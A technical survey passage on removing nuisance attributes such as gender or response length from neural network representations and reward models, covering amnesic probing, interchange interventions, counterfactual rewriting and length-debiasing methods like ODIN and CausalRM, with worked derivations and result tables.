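Developers can also penalise the parity gap in the output directly and leave h unconstrained. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that networks trained this way tend to encode the group more clearly. They trained image models on CelebA for 72 combinations of task, such as detecting a smile, and protected attribute, such as gender. For each combination, they tried twelve penalty strengths and trained a linear probe to predict the attribute from the final layer. The probe's accuracy tended to rise with penalty strength in 71 of the 72 combinations, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, the probe's accuracy on gender reached 98%.

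A network can use such information to apply a different threshold to each group. To test whether this explains the results, Lohaus and colleagues trained another network with two heads, f for the task and g for the group, and combined them:

F = f + a₁g + a₂

Because both heads are linear, developers can merge them into a single head with weights w_f + a₁w_g. This design keeps the nuisance predictor as part of the output instead of discarding it. With suitable a₁ and a₂, F reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as well as a copy of that network retrained with a different random seed did.

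Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's value of g with the median for the other group. For the fairest models, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with roughly 7% when they retrained with a new seed. They made this swap in the two-headed imitation, so the result is strong but indirect evidence about the penalised network. They argue that such a model could count as unlawful "disparate treatment" in the United States, where a 1991 law prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores for different groups.

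These findings apply to penalties on the output and to a method that changes the training labels. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect them to hold in the final layer for methods that remove the group from the representation, but they leave open whether earlier layers encode it. An encoder that satisfies marginal independence may well need the group at an earlier stage to cancel its effect. The toy model of Zhang and colleagues does this by subtracting the nuisance from a measurement that depends on it.

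### The case for conditional removal and its costs

When A and Y have an association that the model should preserve, conditional removal is usually the better target. It allows a perfect predictor, and it kept most of the task accuracy in both 2026 studies. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance, although they accept that it can help when the new data have no task labels.

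The argument depends on the label Y being trustworthy. Conditional removal keeps any association that passes through the label, so if the recorded labels reflect past discrimination, the model will reproduce it. Similarly, if human raters prefer long answers regardless of quality, conditioning on their preferences keeps part of the bias that developers want to remove, though a true link between length and quality would be worth keeping. Veitch and colleagues also show that the causal structure determines which form of independence an invariant predictor must satisfy.

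Conditional removal also conflicts with calibration, which requires that a predicted probability of 70% be right 70% of the time in each group. Suppose that in both groups a score is twice as likely for people with Y = 1 as for people with Y = 0. With the census base rates of 20% and 62%, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 33% that a woman with this score has a high-level occupation, and 77% for a man. A model that converts the score into the same probability for both can't be calibrated for both groups. A later step that uses A could correct the probabilities, but it would restore the dependence that was removed.

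A coarse label causes a different problem. If men with a diagnosis tend to have more severe cases than women with the same diagnosis, matching the two groups within that diagnosis forces the encoder to represent different severities the same way. The representation then loses information about severity that a doctor might need.

In privacy applications, the choice depends on what an attacker already knows. He and colleagues treat anything the diagnosis reveals about tubes as permitted. If the diagnosis is secret, TC-LEACE has a real drawback, because h alone reveals more about tubes after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. Developers also need enough examples of every combination of A and Y, and the rarest combination, such as a chest tube without a pneumothorax, is often the one that matters most.

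Fawkes and Evans proved that even exact conditional independence does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, so developers who need it have to change A and check whether the output changes.

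## Interventions that test whether the nuisance is used

A probe can't show whether a model's output depends on the nuisance A, so an analyst has to change A and see whether the output changes. The analyst can edit either the representation h inside the network or the input x. Edits to h are easy to make precisely, but they can produce activations that no real input would. Edits to x test the whole model, but they rarely change only one property of a text.

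### Erasing the nuisance from the representation

Amnesic probing erases a property from h, passes the edited vector to the rest of the network, and measures how much worse the network performs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used it in *Amnesic Probing* to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They first confirmed that a linear probe could recover each property from BERT's final layer, then erased the property with INLP. BERT's input included the words it was predicting, so its accuracy was 94% before erasure.

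Any damage to the representation h can lower accuracy, so the experiment included two controls. The first deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. The second gives the network the correct value of the erased property and retrains the output layer. If accuracy then recovers, the loss came from removing the property itself.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
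|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes recovered phrase boundaries well, yet erasing the boundaries did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was close to zero (0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). But with only six properties, a correlation would need to be about 0.89 to reach significance at the 5% level, so this test could easily have missed a moderate one. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the correlation that a property can be easy to recover and still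 go unused.

The result for syntactic role is much less clear. INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting the same number at random did almost as much damage. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other useful information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments. With INLP, random deletion did more damage than erasure in two of the three. With LEACE, which deletes only about one direction per category, erasing syntactic role lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 86.8%, while random deletion lowered it to 93.7%. With mean projection, which removes the differences between category means, erasing syntactic role lowered accuracy to 79.5%. BERT therefore seems to use syntactic role, but the measured effect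 ranges from 7 to 87 percentage points, depending on the eraser.

Even a precise eraser removes other features that correlate with A. Suppose h contains a response's quality q and its length L, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with covariance 0.8. The reward head has weights (1, 0), so the reward is q. LEACE replaces (q, L) with (q − 0.8L, 0), which changes the reward to q − 0.8L. Amnesic probing would therefore indicate that the reward depends on length, even though changing L alone does not change the reward.

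The same problem arises with any linear head w. If c = Cov(h, A) and β contains the regression weights that LEACE uses, the edit changes the reward by

−(w·c) [β·(h − μ)] / (β·c)

Since w·c equals Cov(r, A), erasure changes the reward exactly when the reward already correlates with A. Amnesic probing with LEACE just before a linear head therefore detects nothing that a simple correlation would miss. At earlier layers, the result depends on more than this covariance, but LEACE still can't separate length from quality that correlates with length.

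A null result also doesn't rule out that the model uses A, because later layers may use nonlinear traces of A that a linear eraser leaves behind. The result may also not hold for other inputs. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's original training, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random deletion. BERT seems to use phrase ends slightly under these conditions, although the first experiment found no effect.

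### Swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces part of h with the corresponding activations from another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose an analyst thinks the network stores the sum of the first two numbers at a particular location. The analyst runs it on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then copies the activations at that location from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location encodes the sum but the network doesn't use it, the output stays at 6.

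Geiger and colleagues applied this test to a BERT model that judged, with 88.5% accuracy, how two sentences relate. The sentences came from templates, so the correct answer could be built up from the relations between matching phrases. For each relation, they sampled 1,000 sentence pairs and swapped activations between them in every combination, a million swaps per location. They checked whether the model's answer changed as the hypothesis predicted. Probes for the relation between the sentences' objects succeeded at nearly every location, even after correction with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, but the swaps showed that the model used that relation at only a few locations.

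*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model that processes both images and text. Probes on the full activations were 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but edits along the model's vision-language axis had by far their clearest effect at one early layer.

A probe's weights don't reliably show what the model uses either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions incorrectly and studied a probe for truthfulness. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features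 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for influence on the model's answer flipped the answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Some difference is expected because they chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer.

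A reward model's final head is linear, and the last representation is the sum of the outputs of all the network's components, so the reward splits exactly into one term per component. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these terms with the effects of swapping each component's activations between preferred and rejected responses, using about 695 pairs for each of two widely used reward models. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. The linear terms do not capture a component's influence on later components, which may amplify or cancel its effect. Developers therefore can't determine how a reward model uses length just by finding the components whose outputs align with the reward head.

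### Tracing an effect through the network

Causal mediation analysis combines an edit to the input with an edit to h, to measure how much of an effect passes through one component. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used it to study gender bias in GPT-2 and other language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define three effects, each as a proportional change in this ratio:

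- The total effect is the change when "man" replaces "nurse", here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
- The direct effect is the change when "man" replaces "nurse" but the chosen component keeps the value it had for "nurse".
- The indirect effect is the change when "nurse" stays in the prompt but the component takes the value it would have had for "man".

The indirect effect is the result of an interchange intervention between a text and its edited version. Vig and colleagues found that much of the gender effect passed through relatively few components. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. Their edit changes more than gender, because replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the profession. In a reward model, the same method could measure how much of the effect of changing length passes through the part that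 developers keep.

### Activations that no input would produce

Editing only part of h can falsely indicate that the reward depends on length, or hide a real dependence. Suppose two entries of h, h₁ and h₂, both equal the length L for every real response, and the reward is q + h₁ − h₂. The reward then equals q for every real response, but copying only h₁ from a long response into a short one raises it, which wrongly suggests that it depends on length. If the reward is instead q + max(h₁, h₂), it does depend on length, but copying only h₁ from a short response into a long one has no effect because h₂ still equals the original length.

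*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that, across many methods, edited activations often fall outside the network's usual range. Some of these departures are harmless, but others trigger computations the network would not normally perform. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which a swap succeeded through a pathway that was dormant on ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about how common this is.

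Analysts can check whether their edits to h are disrupting the network in general by measuring how far the edits move h and repeating them somewhere they should have no effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does both. Its edits changed the length of the activation vectors by no more than about 10%, which is within the variation between ordinary inputs. Edits at the next token moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would not explain that difference.

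### Editing the text

The most direct test uses pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance. A program can swap a person's name or a single marker word, but most other properties require a human writer. To build *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leave the rest alone. This expanded 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Five other people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the target property had changed as intended.

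These properties should affect a review's star rating, so they are not nuisances. The benchmark therefore lets researchers compare a property's effect on a model with its effect on people. The table shows the average change in rating, in stars, when a review's opinion of one property changes from negative to positive. The model is BERT, fine-tuned to predict the rating.

| Property | Human ratings | BERT |
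|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, but service and ambiance had about 40% more effect on BERT than on people. A property that should affect the output can still affect it too much, and a test for zero effect would not detect this.

They also used the edited reviews to check methods that estimate such effects without them. The best method overall was a simple baseline that finds a different review with the desired combination of opinions and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. INLP matched the baseline at predicting an effect's direction but not its size. A method that trains a second model with an adversary did worse than the baseline. Erasing a concept from h is therefore an imperfect substitute for changing it in the text,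 at least for these models.

### Rewriting responses twice

Human edits are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to rewrite text. But these models tend to make changes they weren't asked to make, such as correcting typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting each response twice.

Let A be 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones, and let r be the reward. For a long response y, a language model writes a short version y₀, then rewrites y₀ to be long again, giving y₀₁. The estimated effect of length is r(y₀₁) − r(y₀), rather than r(y) − r(y₀). For a short response, the model writes a long version, then shortens it again. Averaging the estimated effects over all responses gives the average treatment effect, the expected change in reward when A changes from 0 to 1 and everything else stays the same.

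To see why this helps, suppose the reward is a sum s(A, z) + t(e), where z contains properties that rewriting leaves alone and e contains those that it may alter, such as typos. Let e′ and e″ be the values of e after the first and second rewrites. Then

r(y) − r(y₀) = s(1, z) − s(0, z) + t(e) − t(e′)

r(y₀₁) − r(y₀) = s(1, z) − s(0, z) + t(e″) − t(e′)

The original response may contain typos that the rewrite does not, so t(e) and t(e′) can differ systematically. But y₀₁ and y₀ are both rewrites. If the language model's changes to e don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, then t(e″) and t(e′) have the same average and cancel.

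Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their nuisance was whether a review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these had a reward of −7.6, which rose to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos. Comparing the original with this single rewrite would give beginning with a vowel an effect of −2.0. A second rewrite made the review begin with a vowel again, and the reward was still −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added. The single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative, as did the naive estimate, which compares the average rewards of reviews that do and don't begin with a vowel.

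A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of length's effect rose with this correlation, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues then examined several leading reward models. The naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates, while those for sentiment were smaller. They conclude that much of the reported "length bias" may be an artefact of naive evaluation. One model was designed to correct biases in another, including a bias towards length. By the double-rewrite estimates, it reduced this bias less than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

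The length results need more caution than the vowel test. Shortening a response usually means deleting content and lengthening it means adding some, so the other changes are likely to depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the language model adds useful detail whenever it lengthens a response, t(e″) and t(e′) no longer cancel, and the estimate includes the value of that detail. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on similar rewrites in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, and they call ideal textual counterfactuals intractable. It is also unclear what changing only the length would mean, since longer answers usually contain more.

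An average effect of zero also doesn't establish counterfactual invariance, because effects in opposite directions can cancel, as in the earlier example of long mathematics answers and short casual ones. Rewriting twice can't show whether invariance holds for individual responses, because the rewriting errors cancel only on average.

When a program can change the nuisance exactly, analysts can check each pair of original and altered inputs separately. If the output stays the same in all n randomly chosen pairs, they can be 95% confident that it changes in fewer than about 3/n of such pairs, which is 1% for 300 pairs. This bound applies only to inputs from the same source.

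### How the data's causal direction determines the target

Developers who can't produce counterfactual texts often train the model to satisfy an independence condition instead. Veitch and colleagues show that the right condition is usually marginal independence if the text causes the label and conditional independence if the label causes the text. To see why, let u be the part of the input that the nuisance A does not affect. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only u, so its output can depend statistically on A only if u does.

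If the text causes the label, u affects Y, and A may also be linked to Y. Two separate influences on the same outcome can be unrelated overall but become related once the outcome is known, so conditional independence given Y generally fails. For example, if reviews earn votes by being informative or enthusiastic, an uninformative review with many votes is probably enthusiastic.

If the label Y causes the text, it also affects u. An association between Y and A then generally makes u and A dependent across the whole dataset, but they are independent among examples with the same label.

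The case where the text causes the label also has an exception. Conditional independence is again the right condition if Y and A are associated only because of how someone selected the data (for example, by leaving out unhelpful positive reviews) and the rest of the text adds nothing about Y once u and A are known.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by adding a marker to the words "the" and "a" in product reviews and training BERT to predict the rating, which is a cause of the text. They then switched the marker and counted how often the prediction changed. The lowest rate was 1.4% with a penalty for conditional dependence and 2.8% with a penalty for marginal dependence. Strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy.

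A more natural test swapped positive and negative adjectives in reviews. When the label was a product category, which also causes the text, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to the swaps than ordinary training did. Choosing the wrong condition can therefore increase the dependence that developers want to remove.

The right penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and the label changed. Models learned to predict helpfulness from data in which sentiment and the label matched 30% of the time. On test data where they matched 80% of the time, the ordinary model did worse than chance, while models with a suitable marginal penalty were much more stable.

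For reward models, the text causes the label, because people read the responses before choosing between them. Yang and colleagues, citing Veitch and colleagues, require the reward to be marginally independent of nuisances such as length. That condition is right only if the selection of comparisons did not depend on both length and the preference label, and if u is independent of length. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a common cause can violate the second assumption, in which case their procedure discards more information than it should. For instance, a careful writer may produce answers that are both better and longer. A reward model that ignored length would then still give longer answers higher scores on average, and training it to remove that correlation could make it penalise length.

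## Reward models that discard a length head or a nuisance latent

At least six reward models published since 2023 are designed to keep response length, or nuisances in general, from affecting the reward. Most are trained with an extra component that is dropped before policy training. Whether length still affects the kept reward depends on the loss terms applied to it, and most of these terms compare responses to different prompts. A preference for length can therefore remain when the model compares responses to the same prompt, which is its main task.

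### The terms of ODIN's loss

*ODIN* trains its quality head, r_Q = w_Q·h, and its length head, r_L = w_L·h, with the loss

loss = ranking + λ_L (length term on preferred responses + length term on rejected responses) + λ_O |w_Q·w_L|

with λ_L and λ_O both set to 1. The ranking term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the sum r_Q + r_L, which on its own leaves the split between the heads undetermined.

The length term is

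|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch and L is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the response. The first part penalises any linear relation between the quality head and length, and the second rewards the length head for tracking length. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when r_Q is uncorrelated with length and r_L = aL + b for some positive a. The odds that a rater prefers one response to another are then

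exp(Δr_Q) × exp(aΔL)

where Δ is the difference between the two responses. This is a product of experts, with the length head as the bias-only model. Because the length head already explains some of the raters' preference for length, the ranking loss gives the quality head less reason to learn it.

The last term pushes the two weight vectors towards a right angle, but this alone does not make the heads' outputs uncorrelated. Setting w_Q to zero would satisfy both penalties but make the quality head useless. To prevent this, *ODIN* applies weight normalisation to both heads, writing each weight vector as a direction multiplied by a separate scale.

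Only the length term, |ρ(r_Q, L)|, directly penalises correlation with length in the reward that the policy will receive. The experiments started from Vicuna-7B, a chatbot, and used 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. On the test data, the ordinary reward model had a Kendall correlation with length of 0.422, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. The length term alone brought this down to −0.04, and adding the orthogonality term gave 0.008. With both terms, the Pearson correlation was −0.03. The ordinary model predicted the raters' choices with 70.1% accuracy, and the full method with 69.2%.

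Deleting the length head leaves r_Q unchanged, so it can't explain the fall in correlation. The length head may have helped during training, but *ODIN* does not report a run with the penalty on r_Q and no length head, so how much it helped is unknown.

The shared representation h almost certainly still contains length. Training pushes the encoder to make length readable by a linear head, so a developer who later put a new head on h could probably recover length easily. The method is designed only to make the output uncorrelated with length.

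### How often the longer response wins

ODIN's quality head matched raters' choices 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer of two responses and 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%.

*ODIN* does not report how often each model gives the longer response the higher reward, but we can calculate it from these accuracies. The longer response wins when the model agrees with raters who chose it, and also when the model disagrees with raters who chose the shorter one. Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, so, ignoring ties in length, the shares are

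ordinary model: 0.66 × 0.868 + 0.34 × (1 − 0.393) ≈ 0.78

quality head: 0.66 × 0.824 + 0.34 × (1 − 0.454) ≈ 0.73

The correlation with length almost disappeared, yet the longer response still wins in about 73% of pairs, only five points fewer than before.

Both results can hold because the correlation pools responses to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words with rewards of 1 and 2, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5. The longer response gets the higher reward for each prompt, but the covariance between reward and length across all four responses is zero because the prompt with longer responses has lower rewards.

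ODIN's loss allows this to happen at no cost. The ranking loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. Write L = m + δ, where m is the average length of responses to the prompt and δ is how far this response departs from it. If r = aδ − bm, then

Cov(r, L) = a Var(δ) − b Var(m)

which is zero when b = a Var(δ)/Var(m). The term bm is the same for both responses in a pair, so it never affects which one wins. A model could therefore satisfy the correlation penalty perfectly and still favour the longer response to every prompt. The loss also computes the correlation separately among preferred and among rejected responses, so neither calculation includes both responses from the same pair. The published figures don't reveal whether the quality head actually learned such an offset, but they are consistent with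 it. The smooth-curve correction in *Reward Bias Substitution* failed in the opposite direction, leaving a near-zero pooled correlation and a preference for shorter answers within prompts.

Some of the preference for longer responses may be legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more useful detail. A model could also choose the longer response more often than the raters' 66% without being biased. If raters had a 66% chance of choosing the longer response in every pair, and nothing else helped predict their choice, the most accurate model would choose the longer one every time. The 45.4% is worse than a coin flip, but it could likewise come from a model that uses length only as evidence of quality.

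Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) retested ODIN with two other base models in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Their data came from Anthropic's human preferences between pairs of responses, judged for helpfulness or harmlessness, and the preferred response was longer in about 58% of pairs. The table shows how often the longer response wins, calculated from their accuracies in the same way as before.

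| Chosen by | OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B | Anthropic data, Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic data, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 66% | 58% | 58% |
| Ordinary reward model | 78% | 65% | 69% |
| ODIN's quality head | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| Bias fitting | not tested | 57% | 54% |

ODIN again reduced the preference for longer responses, but it remained stronger than the raters' preference. Zhao and colleagues' bias-fitting method reduced it more than ODIN did.

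### Penalties on nonlinear dependence

Zhao and colleagues start from an ordinary reward model and train a small network f to predict its reward from length alone. They then alternate every eight steps between training f and training the reward model with the usual ranking loss plus a penalty, |ρ(r, f(L))|. After training, they no longer need f. This resembles adversarial training, except that the extra network predicts the reward from the nuisance.

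For any function f of length,

Cov(r, f(L)) = Cov(E[r | L], f(L)) ≤ SD(E[r | L]) × SD(f(L))

where SD is the standard deviation. The two sides are equal when f(L) = E[r | L], so the highest correlation that any f can achieve is SD(E[r | L])/SD(r). This is zero exactly when the average reward is the same at every length. With a perfect f, the penalty would therefore catch the earlier example r = L², which has zero covariance with length. It would miss a reward that is always 0 for short responses and −1 or 1 with equal probability for long ones, because the average is 0 in both groups. In practice f also has to keep up with a changing reward model, as any adversary does.

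The fitted curves support a nonlinear penalty, since reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. After bias fitting, accuracy on pairs whose preferred response was shorter rose from 56.9% to 65.7% for Qwen and from 47.6% to 66.4% for Gemma, while overall accuracy changed by less than a point for each. With Gemma, however, the longer response won less often than it did with human raters, so the method may have removed some legitimate preference for detail. Zhao and colleagues question whether the correct correlation between reward and length is zero, since people often value thorough answers and sometimes ask for long ones.

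Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by length and penalise the sum of the maximum mean discrepancies between the rewards in every pair of bins. The penalty covers differences in the whole distribution of rewards, including both average and spread, but length could still affect the reward within a bin.

The bins also pool responses to different prompts, so even a perfect result would not rule out a preference for length within each prompt. Suppose m and δ in the formula r = aδ − bm are independent and normally distributed. The reward and length are then jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent. But the longer response to each prompt still gets the higher reward.

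Their method has two versions. The unconditional version applies the penalty to all responses together, and the conditional version applies it separately to preferred and rejected responses. To compare them, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They trained a policy on each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional version and 19.8% with the conditional version. The conditional version did better here, although the theory of Veitch and colleagues usually recommends marginal independence, which the unconditional version aims for, when the text causes the label.

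The conditional version was less reliable in their tests of concept bias, an unwanted link between a topic and a verdict. On Yelp restaurant reviews, it reduced the bias linked to mentions of price from 18.9 to 0.5, where 0 means no bias, and accuracy on those reviews rose from 71.5% to 99.0%. On film reviews that mention music, it reduced the bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74.0% to 55.7%.

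For length, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each prompt, ranked them by reward, and averaged the lengths at each rank. Stronger penalties moved shorter responses towards the top. Unlike the pooled correlations, this test compares responses to the same prompt. But it must be paired with a measure of quality, since a model that penalised length would produce the same trend.

### A product of experts without a length input

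Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, adapted the product of experts to reward models. Their main expert has 7 billion parameters and their bias-only expert has 560 million. They multiply the two experts' outputs while training the reward model, then use only the main expert to train the policy.

The bias-only expert reads the same responses as the main expert, but with random noise added to the word embeddings to obscure their meaning. It is never given the length as a number. Shen and colleagues expected a small model with noisy inputs and a higher learning rate to learn simple patterns such as length. Some evidence suggests that such an expert can also learn valid signs of quality, a risk with any automatic bias-only model. With the largest models they tried, the bias-only expert judged about 66.7% of comparisons correctly, and the main expert about 67.5%. In the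 closely related data that Zhao and colleagues used, always choosing the longer response would be right only about 58% of the time.

No term in the loss directly limits length in the main expert's reward. Its correlation with length fell only partly, as the table shows.

| Base model | Pearson correlation, ordinary training | Pearson correlation, product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.393 | 0.299 |
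| LLaMA | 0.277 | 0.221 |
| Alpaca | 0.177 | 0.149 |

These are reductions of 16% to 24%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces length bias to some extent but may not eliminate it.

### What an information bottleneck removes

All of these methods except the product of experts need developers to specify the nuisance. *InfoRM* (2024) instead tries to remove everything that doesn't help predict preferences. It replaces h with a noisy latent vector k, computes the reward from k without discarding any latent, and trains the encoder to keep I(k; preference) high and I(k; x) low.

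Whether this approach removes length depends on the raters' choices. If raters tend to choose longer responses, length helps predict their choices, so training favors keeping length information in the bottleneck, even if length is irrelevant to quality.

Bottleneck methods penalise an upper bound on the information in k:

I(h; k) ≤ E[KL(q(k | h) ‖ N(0, I))]

Here q(k | h) is the distribution the encoder produces for a response, and N(0, I) is the standard normal. Since k is computed from h, this also limits how much information k can contain about length.

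A rough calculation shows how weak the cap can be. In a dataset like OpenAssistant, knowing which response is longer is enough to predict the preferred one 66% of the time. Without other evidence, this lowers the average ranking loss by 0.052, from 0.693 to 0.641. Storing a normally distributed length with an error variance of 1% of its original variance takes ½ ln 100 ≈ 2.3 nats per response (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 4.6 nats for a pair. With a penalty weight of 0.001, this adds a penalty of 0.0046, so the reduction in ranking loss is about eleven times the penalty. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, which outweighs the benefit of storing length so precisely. But the same would be true of a valid sign of quality that predicted preferences equally weakly, because the bottleneck penalizes both in the same way.

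*InfoRM* mainly tests the policies trained on its reward. In a simulation, a larger "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels and scored the policies, which were trained on a smaller reward model. InfoRM kept training stable even when 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong. With human preference data, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's responses in 54.5% of comparisons about helpfulness, and those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model in 12.0%. An extended version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), adds a penalty on responses with unusual latent vectors. These results don't isolate the effect of length, and judges such as GPT-4 can favour long responses themselves.

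### CausalRM and the latent it cleans

CausalRM, the reward model of Yang and colleagues, adds a second latent to this design. It splits h into a kept latent k with 128 entries and a discarded latent d with 512. A linear head computes the reward from k alone. The encoder minimises

preference loss + 0.001 KL(k) + 0.001 KL(d) + 0.001 reconstruction loss − 0.05 adversary's loss

where KL(k) and KL(d) are the bottleneck penalties on the two latents. The reconstruction loss measures how well a linear decoder recovers h from both latents together. The adversary is a linear head that tries to predict human preferences from d, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make it fail.

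The bottleneck on k is the only term meant to limit what the kept latent holds, and in the calculation above, a weight of 0.001 would leave room for length.

The other terms could even push length into k. If raters favour long responses, length helps the adversary predict preferences from d, so the reversed gradient pushes length out of d. The decoder still needs length to reconstruct h accurately, and the only other place to store it is k, where the reward head can use it.

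But the measured effect was the opposite. Yang and colleagues trained their model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They grouped the preferred test solutions by length, averaged the reward in each group, and took the standard deviation of these averages, which would be zero if the average reward were the same in every group.

| Reward model | Standard deviation across length groups |
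|---|---|
| CausalRM | 0.03 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | 0.09 |
| ODIN | 0.12 |
| CausalRM without the adversary | 0.13 |
| One latent with a bottleneck, as in InfoRM | 0.14 |

Removing the adversary made the reward more sensitive to length, so in this experiment the adversary did not push length into the reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that a separate latent makes it easier to keep irrelevant variation out of the reward head. Alternatively, the reversed gradient may have changed h itself, because that gradient passes through the encoder into the language model, which they fine-tuned in full. They did not test either explanation.

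The measure has some of the same weaknesses as a pooled correlation. It can detect curved relations, but it compares solutions to different problems, so it doesn't show whether the longer of two solutions to the same problem tends to score higher. It also includes only preferred solutions, which are all correct in this dataset. CausalRM was the most accurate model in the comparison, and a more accurate model might score correct solutions more evenly regardless of how it treats length. The ordinary models tended to penalise long solutions here, so the result may not hold for dialogue, where raters often favour length.

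### The prefix test and the final-answer test

Yang and colleagues also tested a nuisance they could control exactly. In dialogue training data, they added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to both with a probability of 30%, so it no longer indicated the better response.

The ordinary model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on unaltered data. If the prefix was added to each test response independently, exactly one response has it in 42% of pairs. A model that always chose the response with the prefix in those pairs, and was right 70.6% of the time in the rest, would score about 62%. The ordinary model therefore seems to have relied heavily on the prefix. InfoRM scored 66.8%, ODIN 66.7% and the maximum mean discrepancy penalty 67.1%. CausalRM scored 70.6%, only 1.7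 points below its result with unaltered training data. It also had the highest average on four other datasets, at 61.2%.

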